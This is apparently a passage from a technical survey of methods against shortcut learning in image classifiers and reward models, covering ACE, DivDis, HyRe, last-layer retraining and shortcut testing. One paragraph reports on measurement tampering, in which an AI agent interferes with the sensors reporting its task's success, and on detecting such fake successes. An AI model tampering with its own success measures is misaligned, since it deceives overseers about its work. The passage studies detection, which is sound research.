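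Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE, handles these ratios by requiring disagreement on only some of the photographs. The user sets a lower bound on the share of unlabelled photographs where the true classifier and the shortcut disagree. With two heads, each training step then works as follows:

1. For every unlabelled photograph in the batch, compute the probability that the first head outputs "cow" and the second "camel", and the probability of the opposite pair of labels.
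2. For each pair of labels, select the photographs with the highest probability. With a bound of 0.5 and a batch of 64, this means 16 photographs for each pair.
3. Train the heads to give those labels to the selected photographs, and apply no penalty to the rest.

The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so the heads first learn to disagree on the photographs where they already differ most. For unbalanced data, a variant selects the highest probabilities overall instead of an equal number for each pair.

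If the bound is no higher than the true share of disagreements, the animal and background classifiers together have a penalty of zero. A bound of 0.1 thus permits any ratio up to 0.9, but it pushes the heads apart less. In tests on six datasets, a bound of 0.1 gave the best results at a ratio of 0.9. A bound of 0.5 did best at ratios of 0.5 and below, but did poorly above that because it forced the heads to disagree on photographs that both should label alike. On ordinary Waterbirds, ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached 70.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. The difference from DivDis is within the variation between runs.

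To set the bound without labels, Daniels and colleagues train with many bounds and look for the point at which the validation loss, computed on held-out labelled and unlabelled data, begins to rise. The signal was very clear on artificial datasets and moderately clear on photographs. However, they chose the exact cut-off using the test results, so it may not carry over to new data. The search also takes many training runs, and nothing in ACE stops two heads from disagreeing over an irrelevant feature.

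Sometimes the share of disagreements is roughly known. Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on measurement tampering, where an AI agent may interfere with the sensors that report whether its task succeeded. About 10% of the apparent successes were fake, and the agent never tampered when it succeeded, so the heads needed to disagree in only one direction. ACE detected fakes better than DivDis on both datasets, but a method that also used inconsistencies between the individual sensors did better than ACE.

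### Varying the networks and the data

Nobody seems to have tested the second remedy directly by combining a diversification penalty with a different architecture for each model. *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still trains several models with the same architecture.

Studies of ordinary ensembles give some indirect support. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about images share errors mainly because they belong to the same architectural family. *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* (2025) reports that, for networks trained on graph data, changing the training examples made errors differ most, followed by changing the architecture and training settings. That order may not hold when a shortcut is completely correlated with the label, because every subset of the labelled photographs then contains the same shortcut.

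Changing only a network's activation functions, the simple functions it applies to its internal values, may also change its bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned new activation functions and found that, on several tasks, those favouring more complex rules worked better than the standard ones. On image classification, the learned functions were nearly identical to the standard ones, so the approach may help less with photographs. But that result concerns ordinary accuracy, and the network that performs best alone isn't necessarily the best one to pair with another.

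The third remedy is to collect data with a chosen ratio, but anyone assembling only cows on sand and camels on grass has to know which animal is in each photograph, and could simply label the photographs and train on them. A looser version, such as collecting photographs from farms in dry regions without checking each one, is more practical.

The unlabelled images can also be synthetic. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) trains a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, on data in which the features are correlated. At certain stages of training, the model generates images that combine those features in new ways, and the method trains an ensemble to disagree on these images. This could supply exceptions to the correlation when no photographs of them exist, although greater disagreement was associated with lower average accuracy across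 the ensemble unless a selection step followed.

Some evidence also suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the quantity. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies invariant learning, which looks for features whose link to the label stays the same across several data sources. On synthetic data, making the sources more diverse helped more than increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 examples.

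Rubinstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of unlabelled dataset made little difference to DivDis and D-BAT on ImageNet. The choice couldn't matter much because the two penalties barely made the models disagree. On mildly corrupted images, five models trained with either penalty gave an average of only 1.04 different answers per image, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble.

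## Choosing the final model and testing it for the shortcut

Suppose diversification has worked, so that one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background. Neither held-out photographs from the original source nor unlabelled ones can show which head is right, so choosing between them requires information that wasn't available in training. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few images or checking which image regions each head uses.

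### Labelling the photographs in dispute

In active querying, a person labels the photographs on which the heads differ most. DivDis gives each unlabelled photograph x the score

Σ_{i≠j} |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|

which adds up the differences between the heads' predicted probabilities. A desert cow to which one head gives a 95% chance of being a cow and the other 5% ranks far above a cow on grass that gets 99% and 97%. The person labels the m photographs with the highest scores, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues usually set m to 16.

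When two heads give opposite labels in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right. The top-ranked photographs can also include some to which both heads give the same label with different confidence. Suppose that only the animal head is right on 70% of these photographs, only the background head on 10%, and both on 20%. The animal head is then right on 90% of them and the background head on 30%. If a coin toss settles ties, the risk of choosing the wrong head falls quickly:

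| Labelled photographs | Chance of choosing the background head |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 8 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 0.1% |

Random querying labels a random sample instead. A person can do this before training, and the same labels give a fair estimate of each head's accuracy, which labels on only the disputed photographs don't. But most of the labels may go to photographs that both heads classify correctly. If the heads disagree on only a fifth of the unlabelled photographs, reducing the risk to 6% takes about 25 random labels, compared with four labels on disputed photographs.

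*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a similar rule for systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. When examples are chosen at random for labeling, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size divided by the number of disputed examples. Greedily picking the example that would rule out the most shortcuts avoids this factor, but has no worst-case guarantee.

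### A bound on the number of labels

Lee and colleagues prove that, with N heads, the following number of random labels is enough to choose the best one with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head will be selected. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, limits the chance that a given head's measured error falls outside this range to 2exp(−mΔ²/2). Summing this bound over all N heads and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula.

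In the example, the gap Δ is 0.6 on the disputed photographs. For two heads and a 5% risk, the bound is 25 labels, although direct calculation shows that five are enough. On a random sample, Δ is only 0.12 and the bound rises to 609 labels, when fewer than 30 would be enough. The formula is more useful for showing how the gap and the number of heads affect the number of labels needed. Going from two heads to 64 increases the bound by a factor of only 1.8 if the gap stays the same, but halving the gap quadruples it. Choosing from a large set of similar heads therefore takes many labels, mainly because the gap is small.

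### Experiments with few labels

On MNIST-CIFAR, active querying chose the better head with a single label, while random querying worked with about 32. If one head always follows the digit and the other is right about the vehicle 75% of the time, a label for a photograph where they disagree should favor the vehicle head only about three quarters of the time. Active querying probably did better because it chooses the photographs with the largest disagreement, where both heads are confident.

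Lee and colleagues then compared DivDis with two other ways to use the same number of labelled target images, from 4 to 128, on Waterbirds and CelebA with complete correlation. The first adds minority examples, such as waterbirds on land, to the training set and trains an ordinary network. The second, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains an ordinary network, freezes all but the last layer, and refits that layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. DivDis with four labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative with 128.

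This is a large difference, but the methods use the labels differently. DivDis needs them only to choose between two trained heads, while DFR fits a new last layer to them. DivDis had also trained on unlabelled images without the correlation, which the other two methods did not use. The comparison supports DivDis when such images are available and labels are expensive, but it doesn't show that DFR is a poor method when labelled exceptions are plentiful.

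### Choosing a head without new labels

A person can also compare the heads using Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that affect each head's prediction. On MNIST-CIFAR, the heat maps for a single labelled training image were enough to tell which head used the vehicle. Lee and colleagues suggest automating this comparison by using existing outlines of the objects, for example by preferring the head whose heat map falls mostly on the animal.

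This method requires no labels from the target data, but someone has to know which region of the image should matter. It also works best when the shortcut and the object are in different parts of the image. A heat map would be little help with the tinted photographs, because the tint covers both the object and the background.

None of these methods can help if every head is bad. The scores that Benoit and colleagues report also assume an oracle that always picks the best head, so someone choosing a head with 16 labels may get a lower score, especially when the heads have similar accuracy.

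### Many heads on a reward model

Work on language models gives some idea of how large this gap can be. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. Several rules may fit the same preferences. If people tended to choose detailed answers, for example, one head might reward useful detail and another length.

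Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, put 100 heads on a reward model with 2 billion parameters, which increased its size by only 0.03%. They didn't penalise the heads for agreeing. Instead, each head's output includes that of a fixed, randomly initialised network, which keeps the heads from becoming identical. Their method, HyRe, then uses a few labelled pairs from the new task to give head k the weight

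w_k ∝ exp(−number of pairs that head k gets wrong)

A head with no mistakes gets about 20 times the weight of a head with three. The final score is a weighted average, so a few unlucky labels don't eliminate a good head.

The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of preference tests. Label counts are per type of test. The last row uses weights chosen with the test answers, so its accuracy is an upper limit.

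| Version | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| All heads weighted equally | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best possible weights | 93.1% | 97.2% |

With ten labels, the smaller model gained 2.6 points over equal weights, but the best possible weights would have gained 6.0. An oracle's score can therefore be much higher than what a user achieves. The original models also had no labels from these tests, so the comparison with them favours HyRe.

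With 16 labels, HyRe also improved how well the reward model picked the best of several summaries. Its choice beat a random one 63.5% of the time, compared with 61.4% for equal weights, which use no labels. With one label, the figure was only 60.0%.

On four datasets with realistic shifts, including photographs from wildlife cameras, HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that none of the heads had the behaviour those tasks needed. This fits the earlier finding that models with random differences often still rely on the same shortcut. HyRe helps mainly when people want different things, and the experiments don't test whether it can remove a known shortcut such as length.

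The labelled pairs can also contain the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a newer set of preference tests, for simple cues that predict which answer people preferred. In one part of the data, nine of the ten strongest cues were features such as length and formatting, not particular words. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning that the cue changed the odds of the label by that factor. Using such pairs to choose a head could favour one that relies on the cue. Including pairs in which the cue favours the worse answer would be safer, just as a desert cow separates the two image classifiers.

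Unlabelled examples can help a reward model even if it has only one head. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested this on a task of finding the odd one out among five foods. In the labelled data, four of the five were always fruit, so "not fruit" was a perfect shortcut. A model trained only on the labelled data did about as well as chance (20%) on other kinds of food. A model that also trained on unlabelled examples of the new foods learned the intended rule. This method looks for one rule that works across both sets of data, while diversification keeps several rules and chooses between them later.

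### Tuning without group labels

Before choosing a head, practitioners have to set the strength of the diversity penalty and other options. Many methods for spurious features need group labels at this stage, even if training itself doesn't use them. One is Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network, gives more weight to the training examples that network got wrong, and trains again. Its performance depends on the number of epochs in the first stage and the size of the extra weight.

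Lee and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of models tuned for the worst group, which requires group labels, with that of models tuned for average accuracy, which doesn't. CVaR DRO focuses training on the examples with the highest loss. LfF trains one network to rely on the shortcut and trains a second network more heavily on the examples that the first performs poorly on.

| Method | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without |
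| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DivDis | 55.0% | 55.0% | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 62.0% |

These are the ordinary versions of the datasets, in which some labelled examples contradict the shortcut. Without group labels for validation, DivDis lost less than five points on Waterbirds, while JTT lost 24. On CelebA, DivDis did better than the others without group labels but much worse than JTT with them, so JTT is clearly the better choice there if group labels are available.

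DivDis may score low on CelebA because the dataset has few blond men. With so few, the predictions of a correct hair classifier and a gender classifier are not independent on the unlabelled faces, so DivDis penalises the pair it should find.

Lee and colleagues also tried many combinations of penalty strengths. Settings with higher accuracy on held-out source data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on the target data, so they propose tuning on source data alone. Tuning this way can rule out a penalty so strong that the heads no longer fit the labels. But when the shortcut and the label are completely correlated in the source data, it can't show whether either head uses the animal, so a separate test is still needed.

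### Reweighting and last-layer retraining

Diversification competes with simpler methods. Group DRO needs group labels for all the training data, while DFR needs them only for a held-out set and takes far less computation. The next table shows some of the worst-group accuracies that *SAGE* (2026) collects for these methods. The MetaShift task is to recognise animals when their usual surroundings change. DISC searches for candidate shortcuts itself.

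| Method | Group labels it uses | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFR | Held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and held-out data | 89.9% | 88.9% | – |
| JTT | Held-out data, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% |
| LfF | Held-out data, for tuning | 78.0% | 77.2% | – |
| DISC | None | 88.7% | – | 73.5% |

DFR beats DivDis by 7 points on Waterbirds and 33 on CelebA. Refitting only the last layer works well because the ordinary network has often already learned the useful feature, and only that layer relies too heavily on the shortcut.

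The held-out data must contain enough exceptions, though. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why retraining the last layer had appeared to help even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both sets, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a network trained from the start with the same balance.

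Methods without group labels achieve some of this balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, refits the last layer with a weight for each example proportional to

β exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label, β corrects for class size, and γ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for a cow on grass and 0.05 for a cow on sand. With γ = 4, the cow on sand gets about 43 times the weight. Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR works mainly because such weights bring the groups closer to balance. They expect DFR, which balances the groups exactly, to be close to the upper limit for methods of this kind.

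When the correlation is complete, these methods, like Group DRO, have no exceptions to upweight. In Lee and colleagues' tests of that case, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 26.5%, far below that of DivDis. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 61.3% for JTT on a version of Waterbirds with the same spurious ratio. Results for ordinary training also vary widely between papers, from 7.0% in Lee and colleagues' tests to 30.1% in Benoit and colleagues' tests with a similar type of network. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons across papers.

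The ranking of DFR and Group DRO also varies between studies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO usually corrected models more than DFR did, but often took several hundred epochs instead of a few. Both gained less than the best methods that use explanations of the model's predictions. DFR probably did worse partly because it learns from a small held-out set. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that this problem gets worse with several shortcuts, because the groups become smaller. For example, two classes and three shortcuts, each present or absent, make 16 groups.

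### Diverse classifiers on frozen features

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) combines diversification with last-layer retraining. Its method freezes an ordinary network and replaces the last layer with several classifiers. Each classifier represents each class by one point, called a prototype, and assigns an image to the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's features.

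The classifiers are trained one after another, each on a different class-balanced sample of the validation data. A penalty on the absolute dot products between prototypes of the same class pushes each new prototype towards a direction that the earlier ones didn't use. For example, one cow prototype may end up near cows on grass and another near cows on sand. The final prediction averages the outputs of all the classifiers, so nobody has to choose one.

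To and colleagues tested their method on nine datasets and often improved on the previous best worst-group accuracy, including when they had no group labels. Unlike DivDis, their method needs labelled exceptions to the shortcut in the validation data. If all the labelled cows are on grass, different prototypes may just represent different kinds of grass.

### Strong pretrained models

A better pretrained network can improve robustness more than a special method. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that simply fine-tuning DINOv2 beat all the earlier robustness methods in its comparison on MetaShift and Waterbirds, while fine-tuning the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet did not. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) found much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa,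 a newer language model, than with BERT.

Pretraining didn't remove the dependence on backgrounds, however. In the first of these studies, a DINOv2 network identified bird species with 91.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 68.4% when the birds had unfamiliar backgrounds. When the background was masked out of a network's input, accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 88.8%. The masked result is an upper limit because masking requires extra labels showing where the bird is, but the comparison shows how much of the drop came from the background.

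*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adapts models such as CLIP, using regularities in their features to make them less sensitive to the background. The adapted models had nearly the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds whether the spurious ratio was 0.95 or 1. When the shortcut is known to be the background, such a method is a serious alternative to training disagreeing heads.

These newer comparisons rarely include co-training or diversification. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared rebalancing, adversarial training and several ways to separate the shortcut's features from those of the disease, but it did not include DivDis or D-BAT. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs when the patient's sex was correlated with the diagnosis. Combining rebalancing with feature separation worked best. The methods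 it compared require labels for the shortcut.

### Testing the chosen model

The final test should use labelled photographs that played no part in tuning or selection. Where the shortcut is known, the test should measure accuracy separately for each group. A group of 100 photographs gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points when the true accuracy is 80%. The lowest of several such estimates also tends to be below the true worst-group accuracy, because taking the minimum favours estimates that are low by chance.

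Training should be repeated with several seeds. In Benoit and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, DivDis's worst-group accuracy with one pretrained network had a standard deviation of 10.3 points over three runs, so a five-point improvement in a single run would be weak evidence of a real gain in that setting.

A more direct test is to change the shortcut while keeping the animal, by pasting each cow onto both grass and sand and counting how often the prediction changes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) recommends also measuring how much the model's score changes, and comparing that with the change from a harmless edit of the same kind. For a change from grass to sand, the control would be a change from one patch of grass to another. Without this control, one couldn't tell whether a large change in the score came from the sand or from the editing itself.

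Counting changed predictions can miss a model's reliance on shortcuts when several support the same answer. Suppose the animal adds 2 to the score for "cow", while grass and a photographer's watermark each add 1.5, for a total of 5. Reversing either shortcut alone lowers the score to 2, so the prediction stays the same. Reversing both lowers it to −1, and the model outputs "camel". Measuring the change in score would reveal the reliance on each shortcut, because each edit alone lowers the score by 3.

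Removing one shortcut can also make some groups worse. In Alavi's simplified model, a feature that matches the label with probability u contributes log(u/(1−u)) to the score, positively if it fits the label and negatively if it doesn't. Suppose the animal's appearance matches 90% of the time, the ground 92% and the watermark 70%. Their contributions are 2.20, 2.44 and 0.85. For a cow on sand with the usual watermark, the score is

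2.20 − 2.44 + 0.85 = 0.61

and the model is right. If training removes its reliance on the watermark, the score becomes −0.24 and the model is wrong. The model doesn't rely on the ground any more than before, but it has lost a cue that happened to compensate for it. Li and colleagues, whom Alavi cites, called this kind of effect Whac-a-Mole, after the arcade game.

Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst possible combination of shortcuts, though it can on others. In simulations with this kind of data, 98.4% of the predicted accuracy losses occurred. Neural networks that classified cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts showed the same pattern. A test should therefore include combinations of suspected shortcuts, not only the shortcut that training was meant to remove.

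Alavi also gives a bound on a model's error on edited photographs. Leaving out the allowance for sampling error, it is

error on ordinary photographs + (share of edits that change the prediction) / (1 − share of faulty edits)

An edit is faulty if it changes the animal as well as the background, and a person checks a sample to estimate how often this happens. The bound uses the worst type of edit. With 5% ordinary error, 4% changed predictions and at most 10% faulty edits, the bound is 9.4%. Allowing for sampling error with 2,000 photographs and 2,000 edits raises it to about 16% at 95% confidence. The bound assumes the checking process doesn't favour particular kinds of photographs, and it covers only the edits someone thought to try.

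Alavi's method can suggest edits when nobody knows the shortcut. It first collects photographs that the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. If there are no labels, it selects photographs using low confidence and disagreement between two ordinary networks trained from different seeds. A language model then compares captions of these photographs with captions of the ones the model classifies most confidently, and proposes what differs. When given a library containing the correct edits, the method beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but did less well than with exact edits. Under complete correlation, both networks may learn the same shortcut and confidently agree on the wrong label, so disagreeing heads might supply better candidates.

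Testing on data from a new source can also help reveal unknown shortcuts, but the new source may share them. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that the datasets commonly used to test question-answering models this way differed widely in how well they exposed known shortcuts. Many shortcuts worked in both the training and the test data.
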